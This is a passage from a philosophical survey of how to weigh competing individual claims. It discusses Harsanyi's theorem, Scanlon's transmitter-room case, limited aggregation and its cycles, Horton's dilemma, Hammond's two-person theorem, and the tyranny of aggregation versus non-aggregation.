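The theorem derives the adding step, which Hare's method only assumed. It excludes the other rules mainly through its second assumption. The counting and strongest-claim rules violate this assumption because they produce cycles in example B. Leximin, which satisfied Arrow's restated conditions, violates it too. If the moral ranking follows expected utility, a small enough risk to the worst-off person can be worth taking for a benefit to somebody else. Leximin rules this out because it gives the worst-off person's interests absolute priority.

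The economist Peter Diamond attacked the same assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to a good that only one of them can have, and giving it to either would be equally good. If the moral ranking follows expected utility, tossing a coin is no better than giving the good to Ana. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer. Harsanyi defends the assumption by arguing that our standards of rationality should be at least as high when we judge the common interest as when we pursue our own. This is a reason to be consistent, but someone who values a fair chance could reply that she is being consistent and that the outcomes leave out something that matters.

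The theorem also doesn't remove the need for interpersonal comparison, since equal weights are meaningful only if we can already compare the two people's scales.

### What the utilities measure

Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later developed. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's preferences among lotteries. But a utilitarian wants to add up welfare, and the theorem does not show that these utilities measure welfare.

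Suppose welfare has a scale of its own, and Ana and Ben are both cautious: each ranks lotteries by the expected square root of their own welfare. In one outcome, Ana's welfare is 100 and Ben's is 0. In another, each has a welfare of 36.

| Outcome | Total welfare | Total of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 100, Ben 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Ana 36, Ben 36 | 72 | 12 |

With equal weights, the sum of utilities is higher for the equal outcome, even though that outcome contains less welfare. Everyone in the example satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, and the moral judge adds utilities as the theorem requires, but in terms of welfare she is a prioritarian. If Ana and Ben had liked risk, adding their utilities could have led her to favour people who were already well off. Sen and Weymark concluded that the theorem shows only that we can represent the moral ranking as a weighted sum of certain numbers.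 To make it an argument for utilitarianism, we need an independent reason to treat those numbers as measures of welfare.

Harsanyi answers the related complaint that these utilities only measure attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. He considers a man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but the man's choice implies that winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5. A likely explanation is that he badly needs a deposit for a car and can easily spare $5. Harsanyi therefore takes the man's willingness to gamble as a sign of how important each outcome is to him. Harsanyi also thinks that if someone has risked her life for a university education, we have good evidence that she wants it very much.

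These examples show that choices under risk can be evidence of how much people want things, but they don't rule out other influences on those choices. Two people who want a car equally may still differ in how much they would risk to get one, and their utilities would then differ. Whether Harsanyi's theorem supports adding +4, −3 and −2 in example A therefore depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure which risks the teacher and the students would accept, on comparable scales, the theorem applies to them directly. If they measure how much each person minds the outcome, we also have to assume that people's attitudes to risk track how much they mind.

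## Letting the strongest claim decide, and when weaker claims may be added

Hare's method led to the strongest-claim rule by accident. Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon argue that comparing people in pairs, the step that led to the rule, is the right way to settle a moral conflict. They think adding up different people's gains and losses overlooks what we owe to each person.

### Justifying an act to each person

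Like Hare, Nagel wants an impartial person to imagine being in each affected person's place. But as *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) describes his view, we should identify with each point of view separately and not merge them into one. The ideal is a result that everybody could accept. When interests conflict, Nagel looks for the result that is least unacceptable to the person with the strongest objection to it, so the impartial person compares one person's objection with another's.

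Scanlon's contractualism starts from the idea that we should be able to justify our conduct to everyone it affects. An act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can object to a principle only for reasons of her own, such as the burden it would place on her or how unfairly it would treat her. She can't strengthen her objection by adding other people's reasons to it.

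In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon illustrates this with an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, with an hour left to play. Waiting would not make the injury worse, but Jones would be in pain until the match ended. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

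Suppose the hour of pain gives Jones a claim of 1,000 and missing part of the match gives each viewer a claim of 1. Under the adding rule, we should leave Jones where he is if more than 1,000 people are watching. Under the strongest-claim rule, the size of the audience makes no difference, because no viewer's claim is as strong as Jones's. Most people probably agree with Scanlon about this case, but Mann notes that John Broome and Michael Huemer consider such intuitions unreliable. It is hard to picture a billion small disappointments and judge how much they matter together.

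### Saving one person or several

Comparing people in pairs is less attractive when everyone has the same amount to lose. Suppose Dora is starving on one island and Eli and Fay are starving on another, and a lifeboat can reach only one island in time. The three claims are equally strong, so the strongest-claim rule gives a tie, as it would even if a million people were starving on the second island.

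Taurek accepted this. No one has more to lose than anyone else, so he said he would flip a coin to give each person an even chance. Henning (2023) points out in *Numbers without aggregation* that people often misread this as a duty to hold a lottery. Taurek also argued that if Dora owned the boat, she would be allowed to use it to save her own life, even if two others died as a result. He found it hard to see why a stranger would have to choose differently.

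In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit replied that people may give extra weight to their own interests, but that strangers may not do so on their behalf. I may save my own arm rather than your life, but a third person who can save either should save your life. Parfit also held that two deaths can be worse than one even though no single person suffers both. This seems right, but it concerns which outcome is worse. Scanlon could accept it and still deny that it gives anyone a stronger complaint.

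Several philosophers have tried to justify saving the greater number without adding claims together. Frances Kamm proposed balancing them. Dora's claim balances Eli's, which leaves nothing to balance Fay's, so we should go to the second island. Henning endorses Michael Otsuka's objection that comparing people in pairs gives two ties, one between Dora and Eli and one between Dora and Fay. Fay's claim breaks a tie only if we consider it together with Eli's, which comparing people in pairs was supposed to prevent. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, thinks that balancing still differs from adding, because we can find out which of two groups is larger by pairing off their members until one group runs out, without knowing either total.

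Scanlon argued that Fay has a complaint of her own if the rescuer flips a coin. The rescuer would be deciding exactly as she would have without Fay there, so Fay's life seems to count for nothing. But Zhang points out that a weighted lottery would also take account of Fay, by raising the second island's chance from a half to two thirds. Steuwer replies that such a lottery fails by its own standard, because it doesn't give the three people an equal chance. Zhang's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the case for saving the larger group seems to grow with its size, but on Scanlon's account each person in a group of a billion has the same complaint as Fay.

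Zhang thinks a contractualist principle can tell rescuers to count people, even though contractualism forbids adding people's reasons together to justify that principle. Single individuals must have reasons to want the principle, and for Zhang, the reason is an interest in equal consideration.

Henning gives the castaways a different kind of claim, to have a say in who is rescued. Although Dora and Eli can't both be saved, they can have equal votes. If all three castaways vote for their own rescue, the second island wins. Numbers matter only because of what people want, so if the castaways had all agreed to another procedure, the rescuer should follow that instead. Similarly, many countries put patients who need several organs on waiting lists, although saving one of them typically prevents doctors from saving several others. This defends the counting rule for duties to aid only. It avoids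 adding claims to be rescued, but does so by giving priority to people's right to decide, and someone who is about to drown might reasonably care more about the rescue than the vote.

### The strongest-claim rule in example B

With three options, the strongest-claim rule has a more formal problem. In example B, each person values one option at 5, another at 3 and the third at 0. Each claim in the table is the difference between two of these values.

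| Options compared | Ann | Ben | Cal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 5 for x | 2 for y | 3 for y | x |
| y and z | 3 for z | 5 for y | 2 for z | y |
| z and x | 2 for x | 3 for x | 5 for z | z |

In each comparison, one person with a claim of 5 defeats two people with claims of 2 and 3. So x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, the reverse of the majority cycle.

We could instead consider all the options together, measure each person's complaint against an option by how much worse off she is than under her best option, and choose the option whose largest complaint is smallest. In example B, the largest complaint against each option is 5, so the three tie. This method avoids cycles but violates independence. In Chapman's example, Tom, Dick and Harriet have welfare of (6, 10, 2) under C, (1, 10, 9) under D and (8, 4, 3) under E. The largest complaints are 7 against C, 7 against D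 and 6 against E, so we should choose E. But if D becomes unavailable, Harriet can no longer complain about missing the 9 she would have had under it. The largest complaints are then 2 against C and 6 against E, so we should choose C.

Leximin avoids both problems, but it lets one person's small gain outweigh any number of large gains to people who are slightly better off.

### Counting only the claims that are strong enough

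Many people want to rescue Jones however large the audience is, but would let one person die to save enough others from paralysis. The strongest-claim rule gives the wrong answer about paralysis, and the adding rule gives the wrong answer about Jones. *Limited aggregation* is the view that weaker claims may be added together to outweigh a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in strength. Scanlon suggested this himself, writing that a lesser harm must be serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

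The best-known version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, and is called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five conditions.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and nobody else does.
2. Two claims compete if we can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
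4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The first condition excludes bystanders. The third needs both level and unit comparisons, and the fourth needs ratios between claims, so this view requires more information than the adding rule.

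A rule that adds weaker claims only when they are relevant agrees with both the adding rule and the strongest-claim rule in two-person conflicts, because the stronger claim wins whether or not the weaker one is relevant.

In example A, where the strengths are +4, −3 and −2, the verdict depends on how strong a claim must be to count. If it must be at least a quarter as strong as the strongest opposing claim, both students' claims count and the teacher should drive. If it must be at least 60 per cent as strong, Mary's 2 falls short of the required 2.4, which leaves John's 3 against the teacher's 4, and the teacher should cycle.

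Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person may do for herself. She may refuse to become paraplegic to save a stranger's life, so claims against paraplegia are relevant to claims against death. But she would have to bear a headache to save the stranger, so claims against headaches are not relevant. This test is compatible with Parfit's point that the permission to favour oneself does not extend to strangers, because it uses the permission only to decide whose claims count. Steuwer adds that the test produces the agreement Nagel was looking for. Even the people with headaches should accept that the rescuer must save the life, since each of them would have had to bear a headache to save it.

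Some writers have tried to reach the same verdicts while always adding claims together. We could treat a death as infinitely bad, but then no number of people facing slightly lesser harms could outweigh it. Or we could limit how bad any number of headaches can be in total, and do the same for every other harm. Steuwer objects that once very many people face a severe disability, saving one more would hardly matter, and curing a single headache could matter more. Limited aggregation avoids these consequences, but unlike those theories, it does not give each option a value of its own, and this leads to cycles.

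### A cycle with claims of 100, 40 and 10

Suppose a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against losing a leg 40, and a claim against breaking a finger 10. A claim counts if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim.

- Three 40s beat one 100. Each 40 is more than a quarter of 100, and they total 120.
- Thirteen 10s beat three 40s. Each 10 is exactly a quarter of 40, and they total 130.
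- One 100 beats thirteen 10s. Each 10 is less than a quarter of 100, so none of them counts.

The cycle arises for any required fraction *t* between 0 and 1, not just a quarter. Suppose there are claims of 1, *t* and *t*². Each is just strong enough to count against the one before, so enough *t*s beat the 1, and enough *t*²s beat those *t*s. But *t*² is smaller than *t*, so no number of *t*²s can beat the 1. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim should lose weight gradually as the opposing claim grows. This removes the sudden jump at the boundary, but claims still have no weight beyond some point, so the same kind of cycle remains.

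Suppose all three groups need help and we can help only one. Voorhoeve judges relevance by the strongest competing claim in the whole set of options, so the 10s do not count and we should choose the three 40s. If the person facing death dies while we are on the way, the 10s become relevant, and we should turn around and help them, even though we weren't going to help the person who died. Alastair Norcross presented this kind of case as an objection to limited aggregation.

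Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the dying person's presence changes what would be respectful. It would be disrespectful to let someone die to prevent a few broken fingers, but not to save several legs. Once that person has died, we no longer owe them this justification. *On Limited Aggregation* adds that a utilitarian can face similar reversals. Suppose we must give a prize to one of three candidates, and one of them would be unusually upset to lose to a particular rival. Whether the rival should beat the third candidate may then depend on whether the first is competing. The utilitarian can explain that giving the prize to the rival and upsetting someone is a different option from merely giving it to the rival. A defender of limited aggregation can describe her options in the same way.

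Redescribing an option helps only if the new description picks out something that matters morally, which here is the claim about respect. If we were free to redescribe an option whenever the alternatives changed, any rule could pass the tests for cycles and independence. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems that the cycle creates.

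Mann thinks Voorhoeve misunderstands the reasons involved when he extends his view to three options. The fact that we could prevent a broken finger is a reason to choose the 10s over the 40s, but no reason to choose the 10s over the 100. Whether it counts therefore depends on which two options we are comparing, and can't be settled once for the whole choice. Mann's view fits the intuition behind limited aggregation better, but it leaves us with the cycle, so Mann needs a further rule for choosing among options that each lose to another.

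Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, avoid the cycle by using a fixed threshold. Claims above it concern what people need for a good life, such as the ability to think and move about. These claims all count against one another, but claims below the threshold never count against them. If we place the threshold at 25, the three 40s beat the 100, and both beat the 10s. This gives us an ordering, and losing an option no longer changes which of the others is best. But no number of 24s could outweigh a single 26, even though a 24 and a 26 are almost the same. Liao and Lim also allow us to satisfy either side when all the claims are below the threshold, so we could treat one person's liver spots and leave a million others with theirs.

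### Which claim sets the standard

The groups so far have contained people with equal claims. When a group contains people with unequal claims, Voorhoeve's fourth condition has two readings. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin shows that both readings cause problems even with only two options.

Suppose first that the strongest claim in the whole case sets the standard. Thirteen 10s outweigh three 40s, by 130 to 120. Now add a 100 to the side with the 10s. The 10s no longer count, because each is less than a quarter of 100, and the three 40s win by 120 to 100. The rule therefore fails the added-supporter test, since the side loses because someone with a very strong claim has joined it. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew heading for a group of people with minor injuries. The crew learn that someone in the group is also dying, so they row harder, but their ethics adviser radios to tell them to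 turn the boat around.

Suppose instead that a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. The dying person then does no harm to her own group, because its 10s are compared only with the 40s on the other side. But suppose one 100 faces three 40s, which win by 120 to 100, and three 10s are then added to each side. The 10s on the 100's side count because the strongest claim against them is 40, while those on the 40s' side don't count because they face the 100. The 100's side now wins by 130 to 120, although both sides gained the same support. It would still win if a billion 10s had joined the 40s. Even claims of 20 on the 40s' side would be ignored, while claims of 10 on the 100's side counted.

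One of two repairs Tomlin considers is to exclude every claim of a given strength if any claim of that strength fails to count. Suppose three 40s and one 10 compete against fourteen 10s. The fourteen win by 140 to 130. If a 100 joins them, the single 10 on the other side no longer counts, because it faces a 100, and so none of the 10s count. The 40s then win by 120 to 100, so adding a claim to a side has again made that side lose.

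The other repair works in the opposite direction. If any claim counts, so does every claim at least as strong. A person facing death, with a claim of 100, then beats twelve people with claims of 10, as she should. But if somebody with a claim of 10 joins her side, the added claim counts because it faces only 10s. The twelve opposing claims then count too, so the addition makes her side lose by 120 to 110.

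Tomlin suspects that no repair of this kind can work. If different claims can set the standard for different people, equal claims may receive unequal weight. But if one claim sets the standard for everybody, adding a person to one side can weaken that side's case.

### Matching claims

A different approach matches claims against one another, beginning with the strongest, instead of sorting them into those that count and those that don't. A claim of strength 10 can't help to match a claim of strength 100, but it may still match what remains of a claim of strength 40. Victor Tadros proposed the general idea, and *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils 2019) presents a precise version by van Gils and Tomlin. Their procedure, Sequential Claims-Matching, works as follows.

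1. Find the strongest claims in the case. If both sides have some, pair them off and set the pairs aside.
2. See whether the other side has relevant claims that together outweigh those left over. If not, the side with the strongest remaining claims wins.
3. If so, set aside the leftover claims along with just enough of the opposing claims to equal them.
4. Repeat with whatever remains, until only one side has any claims left. That side wins.

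In the lifeboat case, one 100 and thirteen 10s are weighed against three 40s. The 100 matches two and a half of the 40s, leaving half a 40, worth 20. Two 10s match that half, and eleven 10s remain, so the lifeboat keeps going. In the other case, one 100 is weighed against three 40s, with three 10s added to each side. Half a 40 is again left over, and two of the 10s on the 100's side match it. That leaves one 10 against three, so the 40s' side still wins. Matching therefore avoids both of Tomlin's problems.

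The leftover half claim makes it unclear which weaker claims count, though. Suppose the thirteen people have claims of 8 instead of 10. An 8 is less than a quarter of 40, but more than a quarter of the 20 that remains. If relevance depends on the whole claim, the 8s don't count and the side with the 40s wins. If it depends on the part left over, the 8s do count and that side loses. Van Gils favours the second answer, but it means that when only a thousandth of a claim remains, a sore throat could decide whether someone lives.

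The order of matching can also affect the outcome. Suppose one side has a claim of 40 and twenty claims of 4, while the other has two claims of 20 and four of 10. If the 40 is matched against the two 20s, the 4s remain against the 10s. The 4s are relevant to the 10s, so the first side wins by 80 to 40. If the 40 is instead matched against the four 10s, the 4s are too weak to count against the remaining 20s, and the second side wins. Van Gils suggests always matching the strongest opposing claims first, choosing the matching that best suits the person with the strongest claim, or treating the sides as tied.

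Steuwer also matches claims from the strongest down, but gives people a veto. Someone with a strong claim can exclude any type of claim that is irrelevant to hers if counting it would prevent her from being rescued. In Kamm's example, we can save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Under Sequential Claims-Matching, the sore throat would break the tie between the two lives. Under Steuwer's view, it would be disrespectful to let the first person die because of a sore throat, so she can veto that claim and the sides remain tied.

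In the lifeboat case, the 10s are on the dying person's side, so she has no reason to veto them and her side wins. In the case with three 10s on each side, a veto would not help her, because the three 40s would beat her anyway. But the veto changes the verdict when we add three 40s to each side of the choice between a 100 and thirteen 10s. Under Sequential Claims-Matching, the 100 matches two and a half of the opposing 40s, and the remaining half matches half a 40 on the 100's side. That leaves two and a half 40s, worth 100, against thirteen 10s, worth 130, so the person facing death loses to people facing broken fingers. Steuwer's veto prevents this, because the dying person would win if the 10s did not count.

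The table gives the winning side for each way of judging relevance.

| Left side | Right side | Strongest claim overall | Strongest opposing claim | Sequential matching | Matching with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | three 40s | right | right | right | right |
| 100, three 10s | three 40s, three 10s | right | left | right | right |
| thirteen 10s | three 40s | left | left | left | left |
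| 100, thirteen 10s | three 40s | right | left | left | left |
| 100 | thirteen 10s | left | left | left | left |
| 100, three 40s | three 40s, thirteen 10s | left | left | right | left |
| two 100s, thirteen 10s | 100, three 40s | right | right | left | right |

The last row is a problem for Steuwer. It adds a 100 to each side of the lifeboat case, and the winner changes from left to right. Before the addition, the 10s supported the only person facing death. Now someone on the right also faces death, and she can veto them. Steuwer accepts this change and argues that we owe a new justification to a new person. This is coherent but very close to what Steuwer criticises in Sequential Claims-Matching, where equal additions also reverse the verdict.

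### Horton's dilemma

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton argues that every version of limited aggregation gives an unacceptable result in at least one case. His argument, which van Gils sets out in detail, relies only on the second-to-last row of the table, which sets a 100 and three 40s against three 40s and thirteen 10s.

If the right side wins, one claim of strength 100 beats thirteen claims of strength 10, but adding three claims of strength 40 to each side reverses the result. This is the first horn of the dilemma, and Sequential Claims-Matching implies it.

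Suppose the left side wins. The case can be divided into two separate choices. In one, a 100 faces three 40s, and the 40s win. In the other, three 40s face thirteen 10s, and the 10s win. Combining the two losing groups on one side and the two winning groups on the other gives the original case, so the losing groups together beat the winning groups. This is the second horn of the dilemma. Horton imagines that we save each group by pressing a button. It would then follow that we should save the losing groups if our arms are long enough to reach both of their buttons at once, and the winning groups otherwise.

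Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, replies that these are not really alternatives, because every version of limited aggregation faces the second horn. A small change to the numbers shows this, with a 100 and four 40s on the left, and three 40s and seventeen 10s on the right. We can divide this case in two ways.

| Division | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
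| Right wins both | 100 against three 40s | four 40s against seventeen 10s |
| Left wins both | 100 against seventeen 10s | four 40s against three 40s |

With these numbers, anyone who accepts limited aggregation must accept all four verdicts. Whichever side she then chooses in the combined case will be one that lost both choices under one of the divisions. Steuwer makes the same point with a different example. We must therefore reject the principle that two winners together should beat two losers together, and there is no reason to accept the first horn as well.

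Hart agrees with Horton that the first horn is devastating. It can even make a side lose after gaining more supporters than its opponent gains, each with a stronger claim. Hart thinks this rules out some versions of limited aggregation, and he counts Steuwer's among those that face a form of the first horn.

Hart argues that we already accept the second horn elsewhere. Suppose two people pick football teams, and each player on one team is better than their counterpart on the other. The team with the better players may still lose if the other team plays better together. So it isn't surprising if the value of a combination differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

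The comparison is only partly convincing. A striker and a midfielder affect each other's play, but one person's broken finger doesn't get worse because a stranger in the same ward is about to lose a leg. According to Steuwer, the justification we can offer does change. We can tell a dying person that we are saving three people's legs instead, but not that we are preventing some broken fingers. Someone who thinks morality is about justifying our acts to each person will find this natural, but someone who wants to know which outcome is better has little reason to accept it.

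Van Gils thinks Horton's argument commits a fallacy of composition and relies on something close to transitivity, which defenders of limited aggregation have already rejected. Horton has also argued from sequences of risky decisions. According to PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Horton's paper, Patrick Wu (2021) replies that the conflict has nothing essential to do with risk and depends on doubtful principles about choices made over time. The page also lists a 2024 paper by Kacper Kowalczyk with a further puzzle for limited aggregation. The view still has defenders, including Mann (2026), whose thesis develops Voorhoeve's version and answers prominent objections to it.

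If none of these replies works, van Gils recommends that contractualists adopt prioritarianism, which can produce an ordering for any number of groups, whereas van Gils thinks limited aggregation works only for two. Prioritarians can give Jones's pain in the transmitter room much more weight, but a large enough audience will still outweigh it if that weight is finite.

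## Building a verdict for many from verdicts about two

Counting, adding and following the strongest claim are all ways of judging a whole group at once. Another way is to keep the two-person scheme and derive every other verdict from it. We apply the scheme only to cases where all but two people are indifferent, then link several of these cases in a chain. If each link is an improvement and "better" is transitive, the last outcome is better than the first, even if a million people are better or worse off in it than in the first.

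Chaining together verdicts about two people can produce a final verdict very different from the ones it was built from, even though it seems the most faithful way to extend a scheme because nobody has to choose a new rule.

### A chain from two people to four

Suppose Gwen has a welfare of 1, while Hal, Ira and Joy have 10 each. A new policy would raise Gwen to 2 and reduce the others to 5. Total welfare would fall from 31 to 17, and many people would think Hal, Ira and Joy would lose too much.

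A two-person scheme could favour whichever person is worse off under both options, however small her gain. Applying this scheme three times leads to the policy.

| | Gwen | Hal | Ira | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After step 1 | 1⅓ | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| After step 2 | 1⅔ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After step 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each step gives Gwen one third and takes 5 from one other person. Gwen is worse off than that person both before and after, so the step is an improvement under the scheme. By transitivity, (2, 5, 5, 5) is better than (1, 10, 10, 10). Adding people doesn't weaken the argument. If a million people had 10, each step would give Gwen a millionth, and we would have to conclude that all of them should lose 5 so that she can gain 1.

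Leximin gives the same verdict, because it compares outcomes by how the worst-off person fares first. But someone could adopt the scheme just because she wanted to help the needier of two people, without having any view about cases involving a million.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that if choices are equitable in some sense whenever all but two people are indifferent, then all choices are equitable in the same sense, however many people they affect. The theorem covers three senses of "equitable". It assumes that we can compare different people's levels of welfare, that people's welfare can follow any pattern across the options, and that the choice between two options is independent of the others.

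- *Suppes' indifference rule.* This is the condition that Chapman calls anonymity, under which (1, 10) and (10, 1) are equally good.
- *Suppes' justice criterion.* One option is more just than another if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off, where we may first let people trade places in one of the options. For example, (5, 2) is more just than (1, 4), because trading places turns (1, 4) into (4, 1).
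- *Leximin.* As before, the position of the worst-off person comes first.

The justice criterion comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who kept to two people for simplicity in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* (1966), though he thought most of the concepts would generalise easily. He admitted finding it hard to devise ethical rules even for simple two-person games. In one of his examples, an arbitrator ranks four trips from best to worst: Hawaii, Florida, New York and Chicago. One person could go to Hawaii and the other to Chicago, or one could go to New York and the other to Florida. The criterion doesn't rank these two arrangements, because one contains both the best trip and the worst, but leximin chooses New York and Florida.

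The adding rule and leximin both satisfy Suppes' two conditions, so only the third sense commits us to the policy that helps Gwen.

Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* had already shown in 1976 how a chain of comparisons can extend verdicts about two people to many. Suppose we are comparing options x and y for three people. Gwen, who is worst off in both, prefers x, and the other two prefer y.

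| | Gwen | Hal | Ira |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| z | 1½ | 10 | 15 |
| y | 1 | 10 | 20 |

1. *Place a third option between them.* Some other option z exists, and people's actual welfare in it could be anything. But the rule has to work for every pattern of welfare, so it must also handle the case in the table, where x and y are unchanged and z lies between them.
2. *Compare x with z.* Ira is indifferent. Gwen prefers x, Hal prefers z, and Gwen is worse off, so x is at least as good as z.
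3. *Compare z with y.* Hal is indifferent. Gwen prefers z, Ira prefers y, and Gwen is worse off, so z is at least as good as y.
4. *Drop z.* By transitivity, x is at least as good as y. By independence, this verdict can't depend on z, so it also holds in the original case.

A similar argument extends the result from three people to four, and so on. One extra option, z, is enough for a group of any size, because we can assign it different levels at each step.

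Sen found the two-person rule appealing when we can't measure the size of people's gains. But he doubted that it still makes sense to follow the worst-off person in a community of a billion when everyone else's interests conflict with that person's, and he called the transition from two people to many "a long one". A condition that looks harmless makes this transition possible. It requires that the ranking of two options not depend on anyone who is indifferent between them. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers named it the "elimination of indifferent individuals", a phrase Sen called spine-chilling. Combined with independence and the two-person rule, the condition also eliminates the influence of people who are not indifferent.

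Weakening the two-person rule does not necessarily avoid this. In *Hammond Equity*, Tungodden derives leximin from a very weak condition on two-person cases. He concludes that such a derivation does not require the two-person condition to ignore indifferent people or to use only level comparisons.

### What other two-person rules grow into

A chain leads to leximin only if the scheme favours the worse-off person. Suppose instead that it favours the person with more to gain or lose, which requires unit comparisons. In example A, if the group drove instead of cycling, the teacher would lose 4, John would gain 3 and Mary would gain 2. If intermediate outcomes are possible, we can divide this change into two steps. John gains 3 while the teacher loses 2.4, and then Mary gains 2 while the teacher loses 1.6. In each step the person who gains has more at stake than the teacher, so driving is better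 than cycling under this scheme.

The same method works whenever total gains exceed total losses, because we can match each gain with a proportional share of the losses. The chain therefore turns the scheme into the adding rule. It also excludes the strongest-claim rule, even though that rule gives the same verdict as the scheme for every pair of people.

Comparing the teacher with each student in turn favoured cycling because it counted the teacher's +4 twice. Sen calls the assumption behind this kind of argument *binary build-up*. Suppose nobody's rank in the group changes. If one option is better for every pair in some set of pairs that together include everyone, binary build-up requires that option to be better for the group. Leximin satisfies this condition, but the adding rule satisfies only a weaker version, in which nobody belongs to more than one pair.

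A compromise might be to count the worse-off person's gain double. The first step in Gwen's chain then fails, because her gain of one third counts as two thirds and Hal loses 5. A step passes only if the other person's loss is less than twice Gwen's gain. If Gwen gains 1 over several steps, the others' losses must total less than 2, so the number of people who lose matters.

However, this rule has a problem that no two-person case reveals. Suppose Gwen, Hal and Ira have 1, 5 and 10.

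| Change | Result | Weighted gain against loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hal gains 1.2, Ira loses 2 | (1, 6.2, 8) | 2.4 against 2: better |
| Gwen gains 0.7, Hal loses 1.2 | (1.7, 5, 8) | 1.4 against 1.2: better |
| Both changes together: Gwen gains 0.7, Ira loses 2 | (1.7, 5, 8) | 1.4 against 2: worse |

These verdicts form a cycle. In the chain, Gwen's gain counts double against Hal's loss, and Hal's gain counts double against Ira's loss, so Gwen's gain counts four times as much as Ira's loss. With ten people between Gwen and Ira, it could count about 2,000 times as much. Chaining the verdicts therefore moves the rule back towards leximin, even though a direct comparison of Gwen and Ira still gives Gwen's gain only double weight.

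We can fix this by tying the extra weight to a fixed level of welfare. If gains and losses below a level of 4 count double, Gwen's count double because she has so little, while Hal's and Ira's count equally. This is a simple form of prioritarianism. The scheme must use information about how badly off people are, not just which of two people is worse off.

| Two-person rule | Comparisons it needs | What a chain produces |
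|---|---|---|
| Favour the worse-off person | levels | leximin |
| Favour the larger gain or loss | units | the adding rule |
| Count the worse-off person's gain double | levels and units | cycles, once there are three people |
| Count gains and losses below a fixed level double | levels and units | adding, with extra weight for the badly off |

Hammond's own views moved toward adding up individual welfares. He later criticised much of his earlier work for relying on comparisons between people without explaining what those comparisons meant. His principle for decisions that affect only one person, combined with his assumptions about consistent choice under risk, leads to a sum of individual welfares.

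### Priority without adding

Many people want a view between these extremes, on which Gwen's tiny gain can't justify large losses for everyone else, and trivial gains for rich people, however many, can't justify a large loss for her. As the transmitter room case showed, prioritarianism doesn't protect her from such a loss if the extra weight it gives to the worst off is finite.

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, argue that we face a dilemma. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains for enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. If we reject this, and also accept that copying a whole population makes no difference to which outcome is better, we have to accept the *maximin* principle, which gives full priority to the worst-off person. A tiny gain for her can then justify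 substantial sacrifices by any number of others, which is the tyranny of non-aggregation.

Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, restates the five conditions behind this result. No transitive ranking satisfies all of them, even one that leaves some outcomes unranked.

1. *Minimal non-aggregation.* There are two welfare levels, one for poverty and a higher one for wealth, and two amounts α > β > 0, such that the following holds for a group of any size. Suppose the worst-off person gains at least α but remains the worst off and no higher than the poverty level. Suppose also that some of the best-off people, who start at or above the wealth level, lose at most β each and remain the best off, and nobody else is affected. The new outcome is then at least as good as the old one.
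2. *Minimal aggregation.* There is at least one group size for which, whatever the distribution, we can find amounts γ > δ > 0 such that if one person loses at most δ and everyone else gains at least γ, the new outcome is at least as good as the old one.
3. *Replication invariance.* For any outcomes u and v and any whole number k, u is at least as good as v if and only if k copies of u are at least as good as k copies of v.
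4. *Weak Pareto.* If everybody is better off in u than in v, then u is better.
5. *Pigou–Dalton transfer.* Moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the recipient the better off of the two, gives an outcome that is at least as good.

In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne weaken several of these conditions and still find a contradiction. Their priority condition applies only if the worst-off person stays below average and below a low level, and the best-off people stay above a high level. Their aggregation condition applies only to groups above some size. The only other conditions are replication invariance and a ban on cycles. They require slightly more in one respect, because the new outcome must be better, not just at least as good.

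Their example has 500 people, of whom 100 have 0 and 400 have 200. Suppose that a gain of 3 for one poor person outweighs a loss of 1 for each of the rich. We can raise the poor from 0 to 3 one at a time, with each rich person losing 1 at every step. After 100 steps, each poor person has 3 and each rich person has 100. Since every step was an improvement, the original distribution can't be better than the final one.

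Now consider a group of five. Most people would agree that (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), because one person loses 3 and four people gain 100 each. Copying each outcome 100 times gives the first and last distributions in the chain, so by replication invariance the first must be better than the last, which contradicts the chain.

Each step in this argument puts protecting one person ahead of small gains to others, but the rich lose a little at each of the 100 steps, and these losses add up to a large one.

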